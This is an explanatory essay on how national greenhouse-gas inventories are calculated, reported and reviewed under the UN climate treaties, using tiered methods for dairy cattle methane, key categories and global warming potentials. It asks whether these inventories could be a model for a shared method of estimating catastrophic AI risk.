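# Greenhouse-gas inventories and expert review as a precedent for a common measure of AI risk

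## National greenhouse-gas inventories and the argument for copying them

A national greenhouse-gas inventory is a state's calculation of how much greenhouse gas human activity on its territory added to the air, or removed from it, in each past year. States have compiled inventories since the 1990s, using methods that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a UN body of member governments, wrote for them. They submit the results under the UN's climate treaties and, to varying degrees, let experts from other countries check the work. People who think about how to govern artificial intelligence often look to climate institutions for a model, but mostly to parts other than the inventories. The inventories are relevant because governments that worry about a catastrophe from AI have no agreed way to calculate how likely it is or how large it would be.

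### The basic equation

Nobody puts a meter on every chimney, exhaust pipe and cow. Inventory compilers work mostly from records of what people did. IPCC (2008) set out the basic equation in a primer on its guidelines:

Emissions = activity data × emission factor

Activity data are the amount of an activity that causes emissions, such as tonnes of coal burned or head of cattle. The emission factor is the emissions assumed for each unit of that activity. For example, if a country's power stations burn 10 million tonnes of coal in a year and compilers assume that each tonne emits 2.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide, the compilers enter 24 million tonnes of carbon dioxide.

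For a whole country, compilers repeat the multiplication for every source and add up the results, gas by gas:

E(g) = Σᵢ A(i) × F(i, g)

Here E(g) is the national total for gas g, A(i) is the activity at source i, and F(i, g) is the emission factor for that gas at that source. Compilers add up emissions from small sub-categories, such as cars, to get totals for categories, such as transport, and then for four sectors: energy, industry, land (including farming and forestry) and waste. Removals of a gas from the atmosphere, for instance by a growing forest, count as negative emissions.

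The IPCC acknowledged in its 1996 manual that calculations are often more complicated than this in practice. Rubbish in a landfill gives off methane for years, so compilers model its decay. For forests, they can compare the carbon in the trees at two dates. The line between human and natural emissions is also partly a convention: compilers treat all emissions and removals on managed land as human-caused and assume that natural swings average out over time. But in every case, compilers are estimating something that has already happened.

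### Who does what

The IPCC is better known for its assessment reports than for its inventory guidelines. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded it in 1988, and its three working groups publish these long reports every five to seven years. In them, mostly unpaid scientists review the published research on how the climate is changing, what the effects are and how people could limit the change. Governments approve the summaries sentence by sentence.

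A separate unit of the IPCC, the Task Force on National Greenhouse Gas Inventories, writes the instructions for calculating inventories. According to the IPCC, it dates from October 1998 and took over a programme that the working group on physical science had run since 1991 with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the International Energy Agency. The task force does not assess whether the planet is warming. The IPCC also offers software and a database of emission factors for use with the instructions.

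Diana Liverman and Youba Sokona, who wrote the chapter on the IPCC in Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), observe that the panel avoids singling out particular nations because doing so would cause trouble with its members. A national inventory, by contrast, attaches an emissions figure to a named country. Countries can tolerate this because they produce the figures themselves.

The history of the 2006 Guidelines, which states still use, shows how governments and experts divide the work. In 2002 the states that have joined the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), known as its Parties, invited the IPCC to update its older methods. The task force assembled more than 250 authors from nominees of governments and international organisations. Experts reviewed the draft, then experts and governments reviewed it again, submitting over 6,000 comments across the two rounds. The IPCC's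 member governments accepted the text in Mauritius in April 2006.

The IPCC's acceptance of the 2006 Guidelines did not bind any country, because only the Parties to the treaties can make a method compulsory. They did so for the Paris Agreement in 2018, when they adopted the UNFCCC's *Modalities, procedures and guidelines for the transparency framework for action and support* (2018), which includes the requirement that "Each Party shall use the 2006 IPCC Guidelines". C2ES's *National Greenhouse Gas Inventories* (2018) explains that the Agreement itself provides for these two steps, in which the IPCC accepts methods and the Parties then agree upon them.

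States calculate their own inventories. Each must name an office with overall responsibility for its inventory, describe how it collects activity data and chooses emission factors, and report how it archives the material behind its figures. Governments nominate experts to a roster, and teams drawn from it check whether a country's inventory follows the rules. The Paris rules require the whole process to be "facilitative, non-intrusive, non-punitive". The IPCC takes no part in the review.

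### Three treaties and two groups of states

Three treaties are the legal basis for the inventories. Under the UNFCCC of 1992, all Parties agreed to publish inventories using comparable methods, and developed countries also promised to adopt policies to limit their emissions. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, 37 industrialised countries and the European Union accepted binding targets. According to UNFCCC's *The Kyoto Protocol*, these targets amounted to an average cut of 5 per cent from 1990 levels over the years 2008 to 2012. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each Party sets its own goal and reports every two years under a common set of rules, except that the least developed countries and small island states may report at their own discretion.

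Before the Paris Agreement, a state's reporting duties under the UNFCCC depended on whether it was listed in Annex I. That annex lists the developed countries, which UNFCCC's *Parties & Observers* defines as those that belonged to the OECD in 1992, plus Russia and other countries then moving away from central planning. Annex I Parties had the strictest duties, while the remaining Parties, mostly developing countries and including China, had lighter ones. In the treaty's preamble (United Nations, 1992), governments justified the unequal treatment by their "common but differentiated responsibilities" and noted that most past emissions had come from developed countries. The Paris rules have narrowed the gap, but a developing country may still claim flexibility on certain points if it decides that it lacks the capacity, and reviewers may not question that decision.

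### What AI governance lacks

Lawmakers and companies have begun to demand assessments of catastrophic risk from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, looked at the European Union's AI Act, California's law SB 53 and the safety commitments that 16 AI developers signed at a summit in Seoul. All three call for risk assessments but leave the method largely open. Under the EU's code of practice, which fills in the detail of the AI Act, developers are to use "state of the art" methods, but the code does not define the phrase. According to Jackson and colleagues, specialists do not agree on what the state of the art is.

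California's lawmakers defined a catastrophic risk as one that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The definition specifies how bad an event must be, but not how to estimate its probability. The companies' own frameworks are vaguer. They tend to rely on terms such as "meaningful uplift", meaning real help to someone trying to build a biological weapon, and two careful assessors could disagree about how much help counts as meaningful.

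Researchers have begun to build explicit risk models, but Jackson and colleagues warn that when two groups model the same scenario with different structures, comparing the outputs itself becomes a problem. The problem would be worse between governments. If one government put the yearly chance of an AI-assisted attack with mass casualties at 1 in 100 and another put it at 1 in 10,000, neither could tell without a common method whether they disagreed about the danger or had counted different things. States have not agreed on any method for making such an AI risk estimate (a stated probability, frequency or expected harm for a defined catastrophe over a defined period).

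### Climate institutions as a model for AI

People often compare AI to climate, but they mean quite different things by the comparison. Those who want "an IPCC for AI" are nearly always thinking of its assessment reports. Microsoft's volume, which compares several international institutions as precedents, uses the IPCC as a precedent for building scientific consensus. Liverman and Sokona's chapter mentions the IPCC's inventory task force only a couple of times, in passing.

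Perlo (2025), in *After Paris*, compares the series of AI summits that began in Britain in 2023 with the UNFCCC's yearly conferences, and mostly treats the conferences as a warning. Governments did not reach the Paris Agreement until the twenty-first conference, and they left its core promises on emissions non-binding. Perlo wants AI negotiators to start work on binding rules while the science is still unsettled, as climate negotiators did in 1995.

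Some sources borrow more loosely, from climate policy as a whole. Route Fifty's *AI is moving fast* (2025) recommends a framework modelled on climate policy for risks that cascade from one system into another. A book chapter from Purdue University, *Future trends global AI governance*, lists the climate regime, aviation, organic food and open-source software as possible models for AI governance. *Governing the Unprecedented* points to a UN University institute that wants AI governance to draw on the mechanisms built for climate action.

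The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) describes the proposal closest to the inventories, a system of tradable permits for frontier computing power with random audits and escalating penalties. Nobody can trade permits without an agreed measure of what they cover, so a scheme like this would need its own accounting rules. But it would count computing power, an input to AI development, and the same amount could go into a harmless system or a dangerous one.

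The argument also has doubters, including some of the same authors. Liverman and Sokona think that calls for an IPCC for AI sometimes idealise or misunderstand the panel, including how much it depends on its link to the UNFCCC. They ask whether the most important knowledge about AI is in the open scientific literature, and how insights from companies and the defence sector could enter an assessment without conflicts of interest or security risks. Perlo grants that the parallel is loose. A few countries, chiefly the United States and China, control frontier AI, whereas large emitters are spread more widely. The dispute over China's status as a developing country also never had the national-security stakes of the AI race.

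*Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) argues that most problems of global coordination get easier with time, because the damage accumulates until everyone can see that cooperation is in their interest. With artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work, it argues that the conditions for that change are missing or arrive too slowly. The consequences are not visible in time, the players may not get repeated rounds in which to learn, and whoever defects stands to gain an extraordinary advantage. *Notes from the other existential risk* offers a partial counterargument. Many climate campaigners long regarded China as a saboteur of climate efforts and were mostly wrong, and the essay describes a similar assumption in debates about AI.

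Both sides argue mostly about whether states will cooperate and who should advise them, and hardly at all about the arithmetic.

### The argument in four premises

According to the argument for copying the inventories, states should agree on a shared method for estimating the risk of catastrophe from AI, report the results in a common form and let experts from other states review them, preferably before they bargain over limits. The argument has four premises.

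1. Inventories gave states with opposed interests comparable figures for their emissions.
2. Shared methods and expert review produced that result.
3. Having the figures before there were targets helped states to agree on targets and to keep them.
4. The risk of catastrophe from AI is enough like emissions for the same devices to work.

The interests in premise 1 were opposed. The preamble to the UNFCCC has one paragraph on low-lying islands that climate change could harm and another on countries whose economies depend on producing fossil fuels. Two countries' figures are "comparable" if a difference between them reflects a difference in emissions rather than in accounting methods. The IPCC lists comparability and accuracy as separate qualities of a good inventory. Figures could be comparable but inaccurate if every state used the same faulty emission factor.

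Premise 2 is a claim about causes, and there are rival explanations for the inventories' success. Rich countries kept good energy statistics long before anyone asked them for an inventory, and the chemistry of burning coal is the same everywhere. If those facts explain most of the success, a state that copied the guidelines and the reviews would miss the main causes.

Premise 3 moves the argument from bookkeeping to politics. Governments accepted the first IPCC guidelines in 1994, three years before Kyoto, so the order of events is at least consistent with the premise. There is also a plausible mechanism, since nobody can check a cut of 5 per cent from 1990 levels without a figure for 1990. Neither point shows whether the figures made governments more willing to promise a cut or to deliver it.

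Premise 4 extends the argument from climate to AI, and most of the doubts above concern it. An inventory estimates emissions that have already occurred, while an estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe is a forecast of something that has not happened. The nearest counterpart to the inventory equation would be a risk model, which sets out the steps from an AI capability to a harm and gives each step a probability or size. Someone would still have to explain where those numbers come from, and companies would hold much of the evidence and have reasons to keep it private.

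The premises can be judged separately. Even if comparable figures did little to help states agree on targets, a shared method for measuring AI risk might still be useful, for example to a regulator who must decide which of two systems is more dangerous. AI risk may also resemble emissions closely enough to justify copying only some of the devices used in inventories. Two governments could fill in the same table of scenarios long before they agreed on even one default value to put in it.

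## Tiers: one calculation at three levels of detail

In the basic equation, the emission factor is usually harder to find than the activity data. A compiler can copy the factor from the guidelines, work it out from national data or replace it with a computer model. The IPCC sorts these options into three levels of complexity, called tiers. The tiers let one set of guidelines serve both a country with a large statistics office and a country with hardly any staff. But they make the first premise of the argument harder to defend, since two states can calculate emissions from the same type of source in different ways and both follow the rules.

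### One million dairy cows

In the IPCC's definitions, tier 1 is the basic method, and the guidelines supply its factors. Tier 2 requires country-specific information. Tier 3 is the most complex, needs the most data, and usually involves detailed modelling. *Promoting accuracy in GHG inventories through use of higher-tier methods* (Hanle and Alcobé, 2023), a handbook for developing countries, also counts direct measurement as tier 3.

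Cattle are a good example because countries use all three tiers for them. Microbes in a cow's gut give off methane as they break down its feed, a process called enteric fermentation. Suppose a country in Western Europe has one million dairy cows.

For tier 1, the compiler needs only the number of cows. The 2006 Guidelines contain a default factor for each region of the world, and the one for dairy cows in Western Europe is about 117 kg of methane per cow per year:

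1,000,000 × 117 kg = 117,000 tonnes

For tier 2, the compiler works out a factor from what the country's own cows eat. Feed contains energy, and a few per cent of that energy leaves the cow as methane:

Factor = gross energy × methane share × 365 / 55.65

Gross energy is the energy in a cow's daily feed, in megajoules (MJ). The methane share is the fraction of that energy that ends up in methane, and 55.65 is the number of megajoules in a kilogram of methane. If each cow eats 250 MJ a day and loses 6.5 per cent of it as methane, the factor is 250 × 0.065 × 365 / 55.65, or about 107 kg a year. The total is then 107,000 tonnes.

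Compilers can estimate how much cows eat from the animals' weight, growth and milk yield, by calculating how much energy a cow needs and allowing for how digestible its diet is. Some of these inputs may still be reference values rather than measurements. *Breed-specific enteric methane emission factor assessment in Italian dairy cattle* describes two tier 2 methods for Italian cows. One applies the equation with reference values for the diet, and the other with the rations that the animals actually received.

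French compilers use a much simpler tier 2 formula, which *Taking the diet of cows into consideration in designing payments* gives as 0.0105 × yearly milk per cow in kilograms + 48.971. For a cow that gives 7,000 kg of milk a year, the factor is about 122 kg. The two constants stand in for French breeds, feeding and genetics.

For tier 3, the Netherlands uses a computer model of a cow's digestion. The model, described in *A model of enteric fermentation in dairy cows to estimate methane emission* (Bannink, van Schijndel and Dijkstra, 2011), predicts which processes in the gut release hydrogen and which use it up. Microbes turn the surplus into methane. Compilers run the model on national statistics of how much the cows ate each year and what was in the feed. *Methane emissions from enteric fermentation in dairy cows, 1990-2008* (Bannink, 2011) reports that the average Dutch cow's methane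 emissions rose from 111 kg a year in 1990 to 129 kg in 2008. A million such cows would have emitted 111,000 tonnes in 1990 and 129,000 tonnes in 2008.

| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed | Number of cows | Number of cows, plus feed energy and methane share (or milk yield, as in France) | Number of cows, plus yearly statistics on feed intake and composition |
| Factor comes from | IPCC default for the region | Equation with national values | Model of digestion |
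| Methane per cow per year | 117 kg | 107 kg | 111–129 kg (Dutch cows, 1990–2008) |
| Total for one million cows | 117,000 tonnes | 107,000 tonnes | 111,000–129,000 tonnes |
| Cost | Lowest | Surveys and specialist staff | Usually highest: a research team and data for every year |

With the fixed default factor, Dutch compilers would have entered 117 kg of methane per cow every year and missed the growth in emissions per animal. They would also have missed an efficiency gain, since methane per kilogram of milk fell from 17.6 to 15.4 grams. The Dutch figures do not show that 107 kg is wrong for the invented herd, because they describe real cows with their own diet.

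Even tier 2 can take a lot of work. Hanle and Alcobé include an account of how Colombia adopted it for cattle. Its compilers divided the country into ten livestock regions and the herd into seven kinds of animal. Seven of the regions had no high-yielding dairy cows, which left 63 combinations of region and animal. Each combination needed one factor for methane from digestion and another for manure. To calculate these factors, the compilers had to combine a livestock census, data on the country's pastures and a map of farm types.

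### Where default factors come from

*Revisiting enteric methane emissions from domestic ruminants and their δ13CCH4 source signature* points out that the IPCC calculated its regional tier 1 defaults for cattle with the tier 2 method. So a state that uses tier 1 for its cows is using a tier 2 calculation for a typical cow of its region. The defaults for other livestock come from published research on animals of a stated weight.

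A country sometimes uses the default emission factor for another region. According to *Comparison of models for estimating methane emission factor for enteric fermentation*, Korea's compilers used the North American default for their native Hanwoo cattle, mainly because Hanwoo and North American cattle were similarly productive.

Defaults are rough, but they allow every state to report something. The IPCC designed tier 1 to use readily available national or international statistics, so that any country could apply it. A state that has a count of its cattle but no information on their feed can still estimate their methane emissions. If it had to leave those emissions out, its total would be too low by the full amount. Under the Kyoto Protocol, reviewers could also use tier 1 when a state's own estimate was missing or broke the rules.

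A state that finds the default unsuitable can look for a better match in the IPCC's Emission Factor Database instead of starting its own research programme. Countries add their own factors to the database, and Hanle and Alcobé describe how South Africa contributed some for liquid fuels. A project that began in 2021 with German support collected fuel from filling stations in several provinces, in summer and in winter, and tested its carbon and energy content. The budget covered fewer samples than the team wanted. The results went into the database so that countries in similar circumstances could use them. A state that borrows a factor still has to report where it came from.

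The main drawback of default factors is that they stay the same when a policy lowers emissions per cow or per barrel of oil. A state that uses tier 1 for its cows can reduce the reported methane only by keeping fewer of them, whatever it does about their feed. Hanle and Alcobé give the example of a country that repairs leaks at its oil wells. If compilers keep multiplying oil production by the default factor, the repairs will not show up in the inventory.

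Chile had a similar problem with its forests. In its first two inventories, compilers treated the area of regrowing forest as constant and relied on expert judgement for its growth, so they reported the same carbon uptake every year from 1984 to 2006. The country later moved to tier 3, with a growth model and a forest survey whose field teams visit a quarter of the plots each year. Colombia improved its cattle figures mainly to gain access to programmes that pay for cuts in methane, which required it to be able to show the cuts.

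### Finding the sources that matter

No state has the resources to use the best method for every category. Compilers therefore identify key categories, the sources and removals that most affect the national total, its change over time or its uncertainty. *Methodological Choice and Identification of Key Categories* (Goodwin, Paciornik and Gillenwater, 2019), a chapter of the 2019 Refinement, sets out the procedure. The Refinement is an optional update to the 2006 Guidelines.

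The compiler first converts all gases into a common unit, the equivalent amount of carbon dioxide, and calculates each category's share of the total:

L(i) = |E(i)| / Σⱼ |E(j)|

E(i) is the estimate for category i. The vertical bars mean that the compiler ignores minus signs, so a forest that absorbs a million tonnes counts as much as a power station that emits a million. In Finland's inventory for 2016, the largest category was carbon absorbed by existing forests, at 32 per cent of the sum. Solid fuels burned in the energy industries came second, at 8 per cent.

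Next, the compiler sorts the categories from largest to smallest and adds up the shares until they reach 95 per cent. Every category needed to get there is key. The compiler then repeats the exercise for the trend, ranking categories by how much they have changed since the base year. Once a common divisor has cancelled out, a category's share of the trend is:

|E(i, latest) − E(i, base)| / Σⱼ |E(j, latest) − E(j, base)|

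Here is the procedure for an invented country, in millions of tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent:

| Source | Base year | Latest year | Running share of latest total | Share of all changes | Key because of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal power stations | 60 | 41 | 41% | 70% | Level and trend |
| Road transport | 25 | 30 | 71% | 19% | Level and trend |
| Gas heating | 15 | 15 | 86% | 0% | Level |
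| Cement | 8 | 7 | 93% | 4% | Level |
| Dairy cows | 3 | 3 | 96% | 0% | Level |
| Refrigerants | 0 | 2 | 98% | 7% | Trend |
| Landfills | 1 | 1 | 99% | 0% | – |
| Railways | 1 | 1 | 100% | 0% | – |

The cows are key because they take the running share past 95 per cent. They would not have been key in the base year, when coal was so large that the first four sources reached the threshold without them. They would also drop out if this were a developing country using the lower threshold of 85 per cent that the Paris rules allow. Refrigerants are too small to qualify by size, but they qualify by trend because they account for 7 per cent of all the changes and, together with coal and road transport, bring the trend total to 96 per cent.

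In 2000, the IPCC recommended a different trend formula, which identified sources whose emissions had changed differently from the national total. Under that formula, gas heating in the table would also be key for its trend, because its emissions stayed the same while the country's fell. The IPCC's *Mapping Tables* (2019) describes the newer equation as a simplification.

The 95 per cent threshold was a compromise, meant to cover about 90 per cent of the uncertainty in a typical inventory. *Methodological Choice and Recalculation*, a chapter of the IPCC's 2000 guidance, bases this on a comparison of emissions with uncertainty in the inventories of 35 Annex I countries. In the three inventories that the chapter plots (Norway, New Zealand and Sweden), the sources that produced 95 per cent of emissions accounted for between 75 and 92 per cent of the uncertainty. Usually 10 to 15 sources were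 enough to cover 90 per cent of the uncertainty. The sample contained no developing countries. The analysis also left out land use, and the IPCC noted that the threshold might need to be reconsidered once land use was included.

Arithmetic alone can miss key categories, so compilers are also supposed to use their judgement. According to Goodwin and colleagues, it is good practice to treat a category as key if climate policy has cut its emissions, and compilers should consider doing the same if they expect it to grow quickly. States that have estimated each source's uncertainty can weight the ranking by it, which moves poorly understood sources up the list.

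The procedure has two weak points. First, its results depend on how finely a state divides its sources. If the invented country's compilers split its cows into ten regional herds, each herd would emit 0.3 million tonnes and none would be key. Goodwin and colleagues warn against splitting sources that share a method and an emission factor, but each country chooses its own divisions. Second, a state with no earlier inventory has to find its key categories from rough tier 1 estimates or local knowledge. If the default emission factor for a source is far too low, the source may look too small to need the better method that would reveal the error.

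### How a decision tree leads to a tier

A decision tree is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions. The guidelines have a general tree and more specific ones for individual sources and gases. For the cows, the general tree works like this.

The compiler first checks whether methane from dairy cows is a key category. If it were not, the compiler could use any method in the guidelines that suited the available data, including tier 1. Because it is, the compiler must check whether the country already has the data for the method recommended for key categories, which for cattle is normally tier 2 or 3. If the country has the data, the compiler uses that method.

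If the data are missing, the compiler has to decide whether the country could collect them without seriously reducing the resources for other key categories. If it could, it should collect them. If not, the compiler may use a simpler method but must document why. Ethiopia's compilers face this problem with cement, according to Hanle and Alcobé. They have identified it as a key category and begun work on a national emission factor, but need outside money and technical help to collect data and test samples from the plants.

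The Paris rules have the same structure. Under the UNFCCC text, a Party "should make every effort" to use the recommended tier for a key category. If it lacks the resources, it "may" use tier 1, but it "shall" clearly document why it departed from the decision tree. A Party must therefore explain its choice of method, but it doesn't have to use the better one. *Highlights from IPCC Good Practice Guidance*, the GHG Institute's training material for reviewers, similarly says that tier 1 may be justified for an important animal species if the country lacks the information for a higher tier, but that the country should also show it is taking steps to collect that information.

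Even developed countries use the exception. Hanle and Alcobé observe that these countries still use tier 1 for some key categories after 25 years of submitting inventories.

### Whether different tiers give comparable figures

Two neighbouring countries might each have a million cows of the same breed on the same feed. If one uses tier 1 and reports 117,000 tonnes of methane, and the other uses tier 2 and reports 107,000, the 10,000-tonne difference comes entirely from the accounting method. The figures for this source are therefore not comparable in the sense premise 1 requires.

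Using the same tier does not guarantee comparability either. The tier 2 result depends heavily on the methane share. For cows in milk, *Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Large-Scale Dairy Farms* uses 5.7 per cent, from the IPCC's 2019 methods. With that value in place of 6.5 per cent, the same cows on the same 250 MJ a day would emit about 93 kg each. If both neighbours used the default share, their figures would match even if one had switched to a diet that produced far less methane.

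The IPCC says that higher tiers are generally considered more accurate, but a tier 2 estimate is no better than its inputs. Suppose the second country's survey missed some of the feed and its cows really ate 275 MJ a day. For that intake the equation gives 117 kg, the same as the default. The country would have paid for a survey that replaced a correct default with a figure about 9 per cent too low.

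The equations may not fit the animals, either. Most of Colombia's cattle are of the humped Indian type, but the IPCC developed its equations for European cattle, so the compilers had to adapt them. They also replaced the standard methane share, which they thought could underestimate emissions from cattle on such poor and varied diets.

Switching tiers can also create a false trend. If the first country adopted tier 2 this year and did not revise its earlier figures, it would report a 9 per cent fall in methane from cows even though nothing had changed on its farms. The Paris rules therefore require states to recalculate earlier years when they change methods. This makes a better method of limited use to a state that has feed data only for recent years.

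Countries with fewer resources "can still use comparable good practice methods", according to an IPCC brochure on the 2006 Guidelines. Good practice means that estimates are neither too high nor too low "so far as can be judged", and that compilers reduce uncertainty as far as practicable and document their methods well enough for others to follow. On this view, two states can use different methods and still produce comparable estimates. If neither estimate is known to lean high or low, any gap due to method is error rather than bias, and such errors should partly cancel across many sources.

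This answer is reasonable for large groups of countries but weaker for a single country. A default may be right for the average cow in Western Europe and still be wrong for cows in the Netherlands, where the model estimated emissions of 129 kg in 2008. Because "so far as can be judged" depends on how much a state knows, a state can call the default unbiased if it has never checked whether its cows differ from the average, but not once it knows that they do.

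Documentation makes the two countries' estimates easier to compare. If both neighbours publish their cattle numbers, anyone can multiply the second country's number of cows by 117 kg and compare the two on the tier 1 basis. Applying the second country's method to the first would require feed data for the first country. Tier 3 is harder to check from outside because a reader cannot rerun a model of digestion on paper. According to the IPCC, the 2019 Refinement added a checklist for states that use complex models.

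How much the choice of tier matters depends on what a country emits. In the invented country, choosing tier 2 over tier 1 for cows changes the national total by about 0.3 per cent, which hardly affects a comparison with its neighbours. If cattle made up a third of its emissions, the same choice would change the total by about 3 per cent, more than half the average cut that industrialised countries accepted at Kyoto.

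## Comparability: common tables, units and boundaries

Two countries can use the same tier and still report totals that aren't comparable, for example if one counts three gases and the other seven. So besides agreeing on methods, states fill in the same tables, convert gases into the same unit and follow the same rules about which emissions belong to which country. Many of these rules are conventions that states could have chosen differently.

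### Five principles

The Parties want inventories to have five qualities. UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties on its nineteenth session* (2014) defines them for developed countries, and the Paris rules keep the same five:

- Transparency means that compilers explain their data, assumptions and methods clearly enough for other people to repeat the calculation.
- Consistency means that the figures fit together across years, sectors and gases. Compilers normally achieve this by using the same methods and data sets for every year.
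- Comparability means that readers can compare one state's estimates with another's. For that purpose, states use the methods and formats that the Parties have agreed and put each source in the agreed category.
- Completeness means that the inventory covers the whole territory and every source, sink and gas for which there is an agreed method.
- Accuracy means that estimates are systematically neither too high nor too low, as far as anyone can judge, and that compilers reduce uncertainty as far as practicable.

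Comparability depends mainly on states following the same procedure, while accuracy depends on how closely their figures match actual emissions. If every country uses the same faulty factor for a fuel, the figures are wrong but the ratio between any two of them is still right. Now suppose two steelmaking countries know their emissions exactly, but one reports the coke used in its furnaces under energy and the other under industry. Both national totals would be accurate, but comparing the countries' industrial emissions would give a wrong answer. Under the rules, states should therefore indicate where they have reported such fuels.

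A shared error distorts comparisons of national totals more than comparisons of a single fuel. If the emission factor for a fuel is too low, it understates the total of a country that burns a lot of that fuel more than the total of a country that runs on hydropower. So two totals are fully comparable only if the errors in them are small or affect both countries about equally.

### Common tables

The first IPCC guidelines did not make inventories comparable by themselves. In December 1998, 79 experts met in Bonn to discuss problems in developed countries' submissions. According to UNFCCC's *Report on the workshop on methodological issues related to greenhouse gas inventories* (1999), they concluded that the existing reporting guidelines had not produced transparent and comparable data from all Parties. They proposed a common reporting format that would include activity data and emission factors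 as well as emissions. They could not agree on how much more a state should report; many wanted enough detail for outsiders to reconstruct the inventory, while others worried about the volume of data and preferred good documentation for the less important sources.

The Parties adopted common tables, and the Paris Agreement has its own version. The tables have fixed categories within five sectors, with farming and land use counted separately. For each category, states report emissions of each gas in tonnes and explain their methods in an accompanying document. Developed countries provide figures for every year from 1990. A reader can look up the same category for two countries, divide each country's emissions by its activity data and see whether either emission factor is suspiciously low.

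National totals reported in the common format can still cover different gases and years. Under the UNFCCC's Paris rules, countries are to report seven gases, but developing countries that lack capacity may report only carbon dioxide, methane and nitrous oxide, plus any others that they have reported before or included in their climate goals. These countries may also start their yearly series in 2020 instead of 1990, as long as they also report the reference year for their goal.

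### What a blank cell means

Every inventory has gaps. If compilers simply left cells blank, a reader could not distinguish a country without coal mines from a country that had forgotten to count them. The rules therefore require a code, called a notation key, wherever a number is missing. Here is what each key would mean in the cell for methane from underground coal mines:

| Key | The state's claim | How someone could check it |
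|---|---|---|
| NO (not occurring) | The country has no underground coal mines | Look for mines in production statistics |
| NE (not estimated) | There may be mines, but compilers have not estimated their methane | Read the explanation and make a rough estimate |
| NA (not applicable) | There are mines, but they give off no methane | Ask for evidence, since coal seams usually contain methane |
| IE (included elsewhere) | The methane is under another category | Find that category |
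| C (confidential) | Publishing the figure would disclose confidential information | Ask for the underlying data during the review |

A notation key can be wrong, and reviewers sometimes challenge an entry of "not occurring". They can do so only because the state has made a definite statement.

"Not estimated" would be the easiest key to abuse, so the Parties restricted it. A state may skip a source as insignificant only if its likely emissions are below 0.05 per cent of the national total (excluding land use) and no more than 500,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. Together, the sources skipped for this reason must emit less than 0.1 per cent of the national total. For a country that emits 100 million tonnes, the limits are 50,000 tonnes for one source and 100,000 tonnes for all skipped sources combined. The 500,000-tonne cap matters only for countries that emit more than a billion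 tonnes. Developing countries that need flexibility may use limits twice as high.

Before a state writes "not estimated" because a source is below the limit, it should make a rough estimate to show this, by multiplying approximate activity data by a default factor. Once it has reported a figure for a source, it must keep reporting one for as long as the emissions continue.

Confidentiality is harder to handle. A country with a single aluminium smelter may be unable to publish the smelter's emissions without revealing how much the company produces. States may merge categories to protect business and military information. Developed countries are supposed to give review teams access to their archives, but the public has to trust the merged figure.

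### One unit for all gases

A tonne of methane warms the climate far more than a tonne of carbon dioxide, so adding up tonnes of different gases would be pointless. Compilers first multiply each gas by its global warming potential:

Global warming potential = heat trapped over 100 years by 1 tonne of the gas / heat trapped over 100 years by 1 tonne of carbon dioxide

Inventories convert each gas to carbon dioxide equivalent by multiplying its mass by its global warming potential. Carbon dioxide has a potential of 1 by definition. The rules for developed countries from 2015 set the potential of sulphur hexafluoride, an insulating gas in electrical equipment, at 22,800.

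The Parties decide which edition of the potentials everyone must use, and they have changed it twice. This is how the changes affect the 117,000 tonnes of methane from the earlier example of a million dairy cows:

| Rules | Source of the potentials | Potential of methane | Carbon dioxide equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyoto Protocol, first period | IPCC, 1995 | 21 | 2.5 million tonnes |
| Annex I inventories from 2015 | IPCC Fourth Assessment Report | 25 | 2.9 million tonnes |
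| Paris Agreement | IPCC Fifth Assessment Report | 28 | 3.3 million tonnes |

The herd's contribution grows by a third from the first row to the last, although the cows emit the same amount of methane. The choice of potential can also change how countries rank. Suppose one country emits 102 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and no methane, and another emits 79 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and 1 million tonnes of methane. The second country is the smaller emitter with a potential of 21, which gives it a total of 100 million tonnes, but the larger one with a potential of 28, which gives it 107 million.

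Scientists calculate a gas's global warming potential with models, because it covers future warming and cannot be measured directly. The models estimate how much heat each gas traps, how quickly methane breaks down and how much of a tonne of carbon dioxide will still be in the air decades from now. The result also depends on the chosen period. Methane's potential is about three times as high over 20 years as over 100, because most of the methane disappears early on. The experts at the 1998 workshop thought that other periods might not be necessary. The Paris rules require all states to report figures using the 100-year potential, but allow them to add figures in other metrics.

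Every total in carbon dioxide equivalent depends on a forecast, even though an inventory records past emissions. This is mildly encouraging for premise 4, since states with opposed interests accepted a common number from models of the future. But their case was easier than AI risk, because global warming potentials rest on well-understood physics and are the same for every country. A state that dislikes the potentials can also take the tonnes of each gas from the tables and convert them differently.

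### Which emissions belong to which country

National inventories count emissions where they are produced. If a factory in one country makes steel for another, the country with the factory reports the emissions. The same applies to electricity, and the UNFCCC's rules for developed countries forbid corrections for electricity trade or variations in climate. A country that shuts its coal plants and imports power from a neighbour will report a fall in emissions, and so will a country that has had a mild winter. Researchers publish separate consumption-based estimates, which assign emissions to the country that uses the goods. *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (Friedlingstein 2026) gives both territorial and consumption-based estimates for the largest emitters.

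Carbon in harvested wood is hard to account for because it can cross a border and stay in a building for decades. The IPCC allows several approaches. Under the production approach, the country that harvested the wood tracks its carbon, wherever the wood ends up. A state may use another approach, but the Paris rules require it to supply figures under the production approach too, so that readers can compare countries on the same basis.

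Ships and aircraft on international routes burn fuel outside any one country's territory. States list emissions from this fuel, known as bunker fuel, separately for aviation and shipping, and leave them out of their national totals. By Friedlingstein's figures, international aviation and shipping emitted about 1.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, which is 3 per cent of the emissions from fossil fuels and cement and half as much as the European Union emitted. The sum of all countries' national totals omits these emissions, even if every country follows the rules.

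The separate listing at least shows what has been left out. States must also split their fuel sales into domestic and international journeys to produce it, and the experts in 1998 complained that they lacked good data for this.

### The managed-land gap

The most consequential boundary is between the carbon that forests take up because of what people do to them, such as replanting after felling, and the carbon they take up for other reasons. Trees also grow faster because there is more carbon dioxide in the air, and they respond to changes in temperature and rainfall. A survey team can measure how much a trunk has thickened but cannot tell how much of the growth came from each cause.

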